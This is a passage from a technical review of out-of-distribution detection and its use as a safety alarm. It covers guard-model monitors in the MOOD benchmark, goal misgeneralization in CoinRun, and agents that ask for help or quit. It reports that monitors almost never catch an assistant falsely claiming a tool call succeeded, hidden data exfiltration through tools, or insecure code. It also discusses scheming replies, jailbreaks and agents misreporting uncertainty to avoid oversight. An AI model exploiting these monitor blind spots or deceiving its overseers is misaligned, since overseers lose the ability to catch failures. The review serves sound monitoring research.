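Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Suppose there is one class and two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. For features (a, b) the score is then

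M = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

The point (2, 2) lies 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance and scores 4.2. The point (1, −1) lies only 1.41 from the mean but scores 20, because its features deviate from the mean in opposite directions. If the features are normally distributed, about 12% of familiar inputs score 4.2 or more, and about one in 22,000 scores 20 or more.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. It computes this score at several layers of a network and combines the results with fitted weights. A recent variant, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every feature vector to length one. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure distance to the closest training examples instead of the class means.

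### Disagreement, likelihood and training on outliers

An ensemble of classifiers, or a Bayesian network with a distribution over its weights, gives several predictions for each input. Their total uncertainty splits into two parts. With H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, the entropy of a prediction,

H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement

The average entropy measures label uncertainty (also called aleatoric uncertainty), which remains when an input is ambiguous. The disagreement term measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. If every member gives cat and dog 50% each, the total is 0.69, all of it label uncertainty. If half the members are 99% sure of cat and the other half are 99% sure of dog, the total is also 0.69, but 0.64 of it is disagreement. A detector based on disagreement would flag only the second input.

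A third approach fits a generative model to the training inputs and uses −log p(x) as the score. For text, this is the number of tokens times the log perplexity, so using perplexity instead avoids flagging a text just for being long. Li and colleagues illustrate the weakness of density scores with a training set of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If the set has as many cats as dogs, a model that has learned how common each breed is will typically rate a dog as 100 times less likely than a cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

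Developers can also show the classifier some outliers during training. In outlier exposure, the loss is

average ℓ(f(x), y) + α · average ℓ(f(x′), u)

where x is a familiar input, x′ an outlier, u the prediction that gives every class the same probability, and α the weight on the outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a version that pushes the energies of familiar inputs and outliers apart instead.

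### The argument that these scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object that nearly all of these methods don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution, which is what users of a detector want to know. Feature scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Training a classifier to separate cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may process a dog as an ordinary truck. Li and colleagues argue that better scoring rules cannot fix this.

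In one experiment, a small network trained on photographs of cats, airplanes and trucks from CIFAR-10 classified 95% of familiar images correctly. But the features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A second network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as real trucks.

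To find out how much of the error comes from overlapping features, Li and colleagues used an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images. They applied it to four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD test sets: photographs of objects from other classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and wildlife and plants (iNaturalist). They attributed the oracle's errors on held-out images to indistinguishable features. They then recomputed the Mahalanobis score using only the 32 to 256 feature directions that worked best for a given test set, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. They attributed the error this removed to irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance. For the two transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

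But the best directions depend on the test set. Directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on the other two sets, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD inputs the model will receive can't tell which features to ignore.

A nonlinear detector might find a distinction that a linear oracle misses, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. The oracle also has an advantage that has little to do with recognising novelty. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted linear classifiers of this kind and tested them on new images from the same OOD dataset and on an OOD dataset left out of the fitting. For networks trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC fell from 0.989 on the new images to 0.917 on the left-out dataset, while a score fitted to no OOD data reached 0.891. For networks trained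 on CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 reached by the score fitted to no OOD data.

Such a classifier therefore mostly learns to recognise one particular dataset. This supports the claim that nobody can pick the right features in advance. It also means a better detector could gain less than the full gap between an ordinary detector and the oracle.

Logit scores failed in two ways. First, they had trouble separating OOD images from familiar images with high label uncertainty, such as photographs containing objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared only these familiar images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. Second, some OOD images got high confidence. Striped textures, for example, were nearly impossible to separate from familiar images with any of the logit scores. Across 14 models and the three test sets, a confidence threshold that accepted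 95% of familiar images missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images (range 45% to 83%). Energy, entropy and the largest logit each missed more than 60%.

They also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs based on image captions, every logit score missed at least 95% of the OOD examples, which is no better than guessing. On pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, the scores missed between 83% and 88%. But the caption pairs pose the same task as the training data, so BART may have judged many of them correctly, in which case flagging them would have served little purpose.

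### Remedies that Li and colleagues tested

Adding a logit score to a feature score improved detection on textures but gave no consistent benefit on the other test sets. If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, it also has the same logits, so no combination of the two scores can separate the inputs.

Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes for a network trained on CIFAR-10, though not of handwritten digits, which look little like the outlier photographs. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of the familiar classes, including blurred and noisy ones, and also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. The network had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of pictures, including some it could otherwise have classified. Detecting shifted images can conflict with classifying them correctly even without outlier training. Designers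 try to build networks that give the same answer for a blurred photograph as for a sharp one, and the better they succeed, the harder it is to detect blur from the answer.

A separate class for "anything else" worked only when the outliers used in training resembled those encountered later. One network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

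Li and colleagues argue against relying on epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs, even though it should rise away from the training data. It measures doubt about the model's parameters, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though a new class remains just as unfamiliar. They trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary layer with fixed weights.

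In the earlier example, confidence along a ray levels off at 84%. Training on 100 times as many examples would shrink the standard deviation of the logit lead to about a tenth of its size, and confidence would level off at almost exactly 100%. The objection is strongest for models like this last layer, because the data can completely determine their few parameters. If many functions fit the data equally well and differ only on unfamiliar inputs, like Zhao's two labelling rules, more data of the familiar kind need not remove the disagreement between them.

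Generative models were not reliable detectors either. Li and colleagues fitted one normal distribution per class to a network's features, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as the fit to familiar data worsened. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures. It often accurately reconstructed texture images that the researchers had added noise to, although it had never trained on them.

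Larger models and more pretraining data helped, but slowly. The largest model tested was a version of DINOv2, an image model with over a billion parameters, pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with its features, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector did worse. Some of the gains from pretraining may also be an artefact. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes, did far better on ImageNet-OOD than equally accurate models without that pretraining. But the images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so they were already familiar to these models.

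### The case for the detectors

The best detectors do better than the average over 14 models and four simple scores. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. The best detector for each test set missed 1.2% of plant photographs from iNaturalist and 5.8% of images in OpenImage-O, a varied collection. These figures are optimistic because they come from choosing the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results, but a system that caught even 90% of such inputs would be useful.

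Pretrained models can also hold the necessary information even when ordinary scores fail to extract it. Vision-language models place images and words in a shared feature space. Let a(x, t) measure how similar image x is to label t. A method called NegLabel scores an image by

Σ a(x, t_c) / (Σ a(x, t_c) + Σ a(x, t̂_m))

where the t_c are the names of known classes and the t̂_m are negative labels, the names of other things. A low score means that the image matches the negative labels better. On the hardest test set in the study, the best vision-language model missed 71.8% of OOD images with scores based on the known classes alone. With negative labels from a general dictionary it missed 68.9%, and with about 19,600 labels that a language model had suggested as close relatives of the known classes it missed 51.3%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the OOD objects, it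 missed only 6.0%.

This model's features therefore distinguish nearly all the unfamiliar objects, but the detector lacks a description of what to look for. This fits Li and colleagues' account of irrelevant features better than their account of indistinguishable ones. It also suggests that developers who can list the unfamiliar objects likely to appear could improve detection by describing them to the detector.

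Another defence is that detecting novelty may be the wrong goal. A clinic loses little if a classifier accepts a scan from an unfamiliar machine and reads it correctly. *TrustLoRA* (2025) instead pursues failure detection, a term from its title. The goal is to accept an input only if it belongs to a known class and the prediction is right. By that standard, a confidence score that mixes up difficult familiar images with OOD images is still partly useful, since both deserve a check.

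*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how three detectors differ in this respect, with AUROCs averaged over 56 classifiers and four categories of OOD data. GRAM, the third detector, compares statistics from many layers of the network with those of the training images.

| Detector | Wrong against right predictions, familiar images | OOD against correctly classified familiar images | OOD against misclassified familiar images |
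|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the classifier gets the familiar ones right, but it doesn't help find the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. Softmax confidence is much better at finding those mistakes, but it often flags misclassified familiar images as unfamiliar. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise reports from earlier studies that methods optimised for OOD detection are generally worse at finding a model's errors.

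A system can use both kinds of score. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, a different group from the critics, accept a prediction only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds. They count it as a success only if the input is familiar and the label correct. The second score helped considerably when the OOD images were very different from the training set, and very little when they resembled it. (Their main measure takes the best pair of thresholds on the test data, so two scores can never come out worse than one.)

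This defence works only for shifts that leave the right answer among the known classes. Every prediction on a new class is wrong, so a detector that misses new classes, like the network that mistook dogs for cats, also fails to detect errors.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and largely agrees with them. In 19 settings covering seven datasets, a linear classifier given labelled OOD examples separated them from familiar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. Balachandran describes the two results as complementary. Lee and Kang's warning also applies here, because a classifier that has seen examples of the OOD class may have learned only to recognise that class.

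### How training choices change detection

Researchers usually develop detectors on one standard network, although developers train their networks in many different ways. In a study that appeared in January 2026, Krumpl and colleagues isolated the effect of training. Their 56 classifiers were all ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, but differed in augmentation, training schedule and other choices. The researchers ran 21 detectors on each classifier and tested them on eight OOD datasets.

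Earlier studies had suggested that more accurate classifiers make better detectors. This held for classifiers with accuracy up to 76.2%, that of the standard ResNet-50, where the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Most of these classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which makes them resist deliberately altered images but lowers their accuracy. Above 76.2%, AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.08. This is weak evidence that higher accuracy harms detection, but it shows that higher accuracy does not automatically improve it. Neither trend is visible in the correlation over the whole range, which was 0.04.

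The fall was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct, which reshape or clip the features before computing an energy, and negligible for GRAM. Krumpl and colleagues trace it to methods such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. These methods raise accuracy, but they also compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A detector that depends on unusually large features then loses its signal.

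In an analysis of variance, the category of OOD data, from near relatives of the known classes to synthetic patterns, explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of classifier and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the classifier or the detector alone. SCALE had the best average rank, but it did unusually well on the standard network and sometimes only moderately on others. GRAM was steadier, losing an average of 1.7 percentage points on the other networks. The researchers recommend steadier detectors for classifiers with heavily customised training. Their main results cover one architecture, though a preliminary check on transformers agreed with them.

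### How the test set decides which detector looks best

Even with the classifier fixed, the ranking of detectors changes with the OOD data. These are the results of Rozumnyi and colleagues for EVA02-L on seven of their test sets, with the detector that missed the fewest images on each:

| Test set | Missed at 5% false alarms | Best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | ViM |
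| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO |
| Places | 25.3% | NNGuide |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | NAC |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

A paper could conclude that detection is nearly solved if it tested on plants, or that it mostly fails if it tested on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Four other detectors each ranked first in at least one test. AUROC can also make a weak detector look good. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best AUROC for EVA02-L was 0.842, but the best detector missed almost two thirds of the images.

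That last test set is hard because its images come from the same source as the familiar ones and were once labelled as members of known classes. The researchers started with ImageNet's validation images, 2,597 of which a recent re-examination had left without a class. Annotators checked each of these and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that had been labelled "electric ray". Most other test sets come from different sources, so a detector may score well on them partly by picking up differences in camera, framing or background rather than by recognising new objects. With 655 images, the standard error of a miss rate is below 2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the difficulty.

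Errors in a test set can also lower a detector's score. Some popular OOD sets contain many objects from ImageNet's own classes, and a detector that correctly accepts such an image is counted as having missed it. To prevent this, researchers inspected every image when building some sets, such as NINCO. Pretraining can inflate scores instead. EVA02-L missed only 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD, perhaps partly because it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of that set.

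Balachandran found an extreme case of a faulty test set while checking a detector on scanned documents. Memos were the designated OOD class, and the detector's AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. But memos were one of the classifier's training classes and were also in the data used to fit the detector, so the detector had correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Such faults seem uncommon in standard benchmarks. A test for them, applied to 24 common pairs of familiar and OOD datasets, flagged only one, and it did so because that pair is hard to separate.

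Detectors' performance also depends on the test data when the inputs aren't photographs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on agents that control a simulated lunar lander, using nine kinds of anomaly. A detector based on the density of states was best at detecting a stuck actuator, while another was best at detecting altered physics but took longer to raise an alarm.

Designers often use OOD examples to choose a detector's settings. Lee and Kang measured how much this inflates the reported results. Choosing one constant on a separate validation dataset did no measurable harm. Fitting a combination of 13 scores to examples from the test dataset raised the AUROC reported for CIFAR-100 networks from 0.808 to 0.852, but the AUROC was 0.804 when they left that dataset out of the fitting. Testing on new images from the same dataset could not reveal the problem, because the fitted detector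 recognised that dataset in the new images too. A developer comparing tuned detectors therefore needs at least one OOD dataset that was not used for tuning, preferably one that resembles the inputs the system is likely to receive.

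## Experiments: unfamiliarity alarms as a safety signal

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates how much an input differs from the training data. An operator who uses it as a safety alarm also wants to know whether the model's prediction is wrong and whether acting on it would be dangerous. A model can answer an unfamiliar input correctly, as when a chatbot gives sound advice in a language that its safety training left out, and it can get a familiar input wrong. A wrong answer does no harm if someone corrects it before anyone acts on it.

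### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In simulation, it completed 57 of 100 attempts with unaltered images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. When they changed the colours instead, it completed all 100. That result is surprisingly good, and all the runs used a single random seed. Still, a detector that flagged every recoloured image and accepted every unaltered one would have raised only false alarms on the recoloured images and missed 43 failures on the unaltered ones.

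Mahato and Ren instead trained a linear classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed attempts with the black rectangle, it picked out those steps with an AUROC of 0.972, though the training and test attempts began from the same starting positions, which makes the task easier. They set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from unaltered runs. Warnings were active for less than 3% of the steps in those runs, but each run has so many steps that there were still 3.32 separate warnings per run.

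Greater distance from the training data can even go with fewer failures. In *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate phones and computers through the screen, inputs farther from the centre of the data tended to have higher success rates.

Another approach is to monitor a model's error rate. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raises an alarm when a lower bound on a classifier's average error in use exceeds an upper bound on its original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a preset limit, however long the monitor runs. Correct answers are usually missing in use, so the method relies on the classifier's uncertainty, which must still separate right from wrong predictions reasonably well after the inputs shift. If the shift produces confident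 errors, the limit on false alarms still holds, but the alarm may never sound. Because the method tracks average error over a stream of inputs, an operator can use it to learn that a model needs retraining, but not which predictions to distrust.

### Plaut's case for caution

Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher who worked on these questions at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI systems should notice unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. He reasons that developers are unlikely to release a system that behaved badly in training, so bad behavior in use is probably caused by some difference between training and use. He allows for exceptions, including failures that developers saw but did not fix, failures too rare to show up in training, and harm from several agents interacting when each is safe alone.

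Plaut considers several ways to avoid the problem and finds them all incomplete. Training on every possible situation is impractical, and a system may meet situations that did not exist during training. Developers also cannot build a system that always generalises correctly. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on counters holding only mugs and ingredients. If a counter also holds a vase, breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three. The same ambiguity arises in Zhao's two labelling rules. Constant human supervision would settle such questions, but there may be too many agents to watch and too little time to react, and an AI supervisor could also misgeneralise.

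He therefore wants the agent itself to ask a person for supervision when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and to do something safe, such as nothing, until the person answers. One person could then supervise many agents.

The coffee robot example applies best to narrowly trained systems. A robot built on a current language model would have a lot of text about vases in its training data, so it would probably avoid breaking one. But it couldn't learn from that text whether its owner wants a particular vase moved, so it would still have to ask.

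Asking for help takes up a supervisor's time, and it becomes unworkable when each supervisor has too many agents. Plaut replies that in high-stakes uses, nobody should deploy agents they cannot at least partly supervise. He thinks commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy them anyway, so he also studies agents that must be cautious without help.

He concedes that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its developers', would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid oversight. He intends his method for training, not for catching misbehaviour after release. It aims to make the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask for help. Its requests for help can therefore be trusted only if training succeeds, and developers need a monitor outside the agent in case training fails.

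### The MOOD benchmark

For language models, that monitor is often a guard model, a classifier trained to flag unsafe conversations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether guard models recognise kinds of failure missing from their training data, and whether OOD detectors help. Existing guard models have trained on large collections of known failures, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

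It has seven held-out kinds of failure. In four of them, the prompts themselves are unlike those in training:

- jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to disregard its safety training
- deception about tools that are missing or have failed
- hidden use of tools, such as secretly sending a user's data to a third party
- insecure computer code

In the other three, the prompts are ordinary and only the model's reply is unusual. The replies show scheming (the model writes that it may be under test and plans to cause harm later), extreme flattery, or attempts to control the user. The researchers used another language model to check that these failures were absent from the training set. Similar text occurs in the base models' pretraining data, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn most of their safety behaviour after pretraining.

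They set each monitor's threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations raised an alarm. To combine a guard model with a detector, they added the two scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so no held-out failure influenced the setting. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations, and another used the perplexity of the conversation. The table gives the recall of monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

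| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
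| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the rise from 38.8% to 45.7% as their main result. Those averages include the familiar kinds of failure, which the guard model already caught. Recall on the held-out kinds alone rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

All of that gain came from four of the seven kinds. Average recall stayed at about 1% on insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools. In the researchers' example, tool calls always succeed in the training data and those conversations are labelled safe, so the guard model accepts a conversation in which a call fails and the assistant claims it succeeded. Perplexity helps little because it averages over the whole conversation, and the false claim may take up only a few words. Flattery is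 easier to detect with perplexity because it affects most of a reply.

An ensemble of five guard models, which gave each conversation the most unsafe rating from any member, had an average recall of 37.1%, slightly below that of a single model. The members' outputs were highly correlated. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found reward models that made the same mistakes as each other. Another monitor, a language model prompted to score conversations against written rules, had a recall of 18.2% when built on Gemma 2 9B and 0% on each of the other five base models. Because it occasionally gave a safe conversation a very bad score, the threshold had to be set so low that the monitor missed nearly all unsafe conversations.

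Adding both detectors raised recall for all six base models, though by very different amounts. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 36.7% with them, slightly more than the 36.0% that a guard model about 20 times larger reached without them. For Gemma 2 27B, recall rose only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The researchers suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

Lowering the guard model's threshold is a simpler way to catch more failures. At a false positive rate of 2%, the Gemma 2 9B guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1%, nearly as high as with both detectors at 1%. Adding the Mahalanobis detector at 2% raised recall to 56.3%, so a developer who can tolerate more false alarms may gain more from the detectors.

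### More varied training data

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than the restricted set contains, and that variety might teach them to recognise new kinds. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding the held-out sets to the training data. Some of these sets resemble one another, so training on one can help with another without teaching the model anything general. To separate the two effects, they trained a separate guard model with each of six sets and counted a failure of the seventh kind as caught if any of the six models flagged it. They compared this with a single guard model trained on all six sets together.

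The combined model did much better than the six separate models on scheming and hidden tool use, and about the same on most other kinds. With Gemma 2 2B, recall rose from 36% to 70% on scheming and from 8% to 23% on hidden tool use, but fell from 17% to 8% on deception about missing tools. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the combined model because each separate model could flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could raise up to six times as many false alarms. The researchers conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

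### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations like those in training. To test less familiar ones, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The Gemma 2 9B guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with the perplexity detector, and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector. If 1% of a chatbot's users wrote in Swahili, they would cause about as many false alarms with the Mahalanobis detector as all the other users together.

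The researchers then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. False alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. This fix needs few examples, but somebody must first notice the problem and check that the conversations are harmless. The false alarm rate is also still far above the intended 1%, and other harmless but unfamiliar inputs, such as a new file format, could set off the alarm in the same way.

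*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It treats safety as OOD detection. Its system learns what acceptable text looks like, without training on harmful examples, and flags anything far from it. A version fitted only to safe English text worked in more than 14 languages, and its false positive rates were up to 40 times lower than those of specialised safety models. The system compares texts in a semantic space, where a sentence and its translation may lie close together. The paper's benchmarks cover harms such as toxicity, hate speech and jailbreaks, which often differ in meaning from ordinary requests. A false statement that a tool call succeeded may hardly differ in meaning from a true one, so these results do not show that the method would catch the failures that MOOD's monitors missed.

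### How many alarms are real

The value of an alarm also depends on how common the failures are. If a share π of conversations is unsafe and a monitor has recall r and false positive rate f, then the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is unsafe, and the monitor has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are unsafe, and the monitor flags 45 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 safe ones, or 999. Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms are real, about 4%. That share rises to 31% if one conversation in 100 is unsafe and falls below 0.5% if one in 10,000 is.

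At a recall of 38.8%, the guard model would flag about 39 of the 100 unsafe conversations. The two detectors would catch six or seven more without adding to the false alarms on familiar conversations. At a recall of 45%, half of all alarms would be real only if the false positive rate were about 0.045%, less than a twentieth of the rate in the benchmark.

Whether 4% is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. If a person spends two minutes on each one, 100,000 conversations require about 35 hours of review, which a company might pay for to find 45 serious failures. Blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt 22 harmless ones for each unsafe one. A second, more expensive check can raise the share of alarms that are real. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 40 real and 10 false alarms remain. This assumes that the same conversations don't mislead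 both checks, and the high correlation among the guard models in the ensemble suggests that such independence is hard to achieve.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. Researchers have tested this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so heading for the coin and heading right earn the same reward. When the coin is somewhere else, the trained agent usually runs past it to the right-hand wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations of this kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills under distribution shift but pursues the wrong goal.

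In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in varying places. To decide when it should ask, they tried five rules based on how sure the agent was of its next action, as well as an anomaly detector applied to either the screen image or the agent's internal features.

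Asking for help always improved the results. But the rules based on uncertainty led the agent to ask mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask just as often, but at random moments. This worked much better than the uncertainty rules and about as well as the anomaly detectors, probably because many of the random requests came early in the level.

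To find out how much better a rule could be, they trained two more rules on the test levels, which a real developer could not do. The rule that used the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used the agent's internal features asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), mainly near ledges, where an agent might jump over a coin. Both did far better than asking at random.

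Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. Running right was enough to earn the reward during training, so the network did not need to represent the coin, and a detector built on its features could not detect that the coin had moved.

Plaut reports that in later experiments on CoinRun and a maze game, a simple time rule outperformed sophisticated OOD detectors. The agent asked for help after spending a while on a level without solving it, regardless of how unfamiliar its inputs were. The rule presumably works because the expert can still go back for a missed coin. If the first mistake were irreversible, the request would come too late.

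Slightly more varied training also solved the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected them anywhere in the level. But the developers knew which feature to vary, and an alarm is meant to cover the features nobody thought of.

Wu and colleagues tested screen-operating agents that request help. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar tasks, the best existing detector also accepted 32% to 49% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the device type. Their own detector groups training inputs by distance from the centre of the data and flags inputs whose distances fit none of the groups. When the agent handed flagged steps to a larger model, its success rate per step rose by 9.40%. The detector separated several test collections perfectly from the training collection, but Lee and Kang's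 warning applies here, since the detector may partly have been distinguishing which collection a screenshot came from.

### Telling agents that they may quit

When no expert is available, an agent can stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out an important detail, such as which of several people should get access to a house. Another language model rated each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

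The researchers compared three prompts: one that did not mention quitting, one that allowed the agent to quit at any time, and one that required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Allowing the agent to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The explicit requirement raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

The averages combine very different responses. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the explicit instruction, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no change in helpfulness. GPT-4o quit 58% and lost 0.31 points of helpfulness. GPT-5 quit only 12% and still scored 2.11 for safety, because it started at 1.78. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. Helpfulness fell by 0.10 on average across the six proprietary models, but small gains among the open-weight models brought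 the overall change close to zero.

Quitting reduced helpfulness only slightly, partly because most agents scored only around 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with. The tasks were designed to be risky, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. An agent that quits 72% of dangerous tasks might also quit many ordinary ones, since almost any real action could have a negative consequence. Because the prompt is about danger and missing information, an agent can follow it without judging whether the situation is unfamiliar.

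### Guarantees for asking a mentor

Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that assumption. If μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps is the product

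μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding a catastrophe over 1,000 steps and about a 0.005% chance over 10,000, so a small constant risk is too high over a long period. The agent cannot learn by causing a catastrophe and doing better next time, but it can ask a mentor what to do.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either constantly asks its mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Its performance approaches the mentor's over time, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The number of requests can still grow. For example, an agent that asked √T times in T steps would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a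 million.

In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent's basic rule is to act on what it has learned if the current situation is close to earlier relevant ones in which it asked for help, and to ask again otherwise. Plaut has also proved a similar result, under stronger assumptions, for agents that have no mentor but have a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.

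These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be equally careless. They also depend on a measure of distance that reflects what matters for the decision. A level with a moved coin could be close to a familiar one when measured by the CoinRun agent's internal features, and the agent would then act without asking the mentor. Plaut lists it as an open question whether standard OOD detectors correspond to any meaningful measure of similarity.

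### A negative result in reinforcement learning

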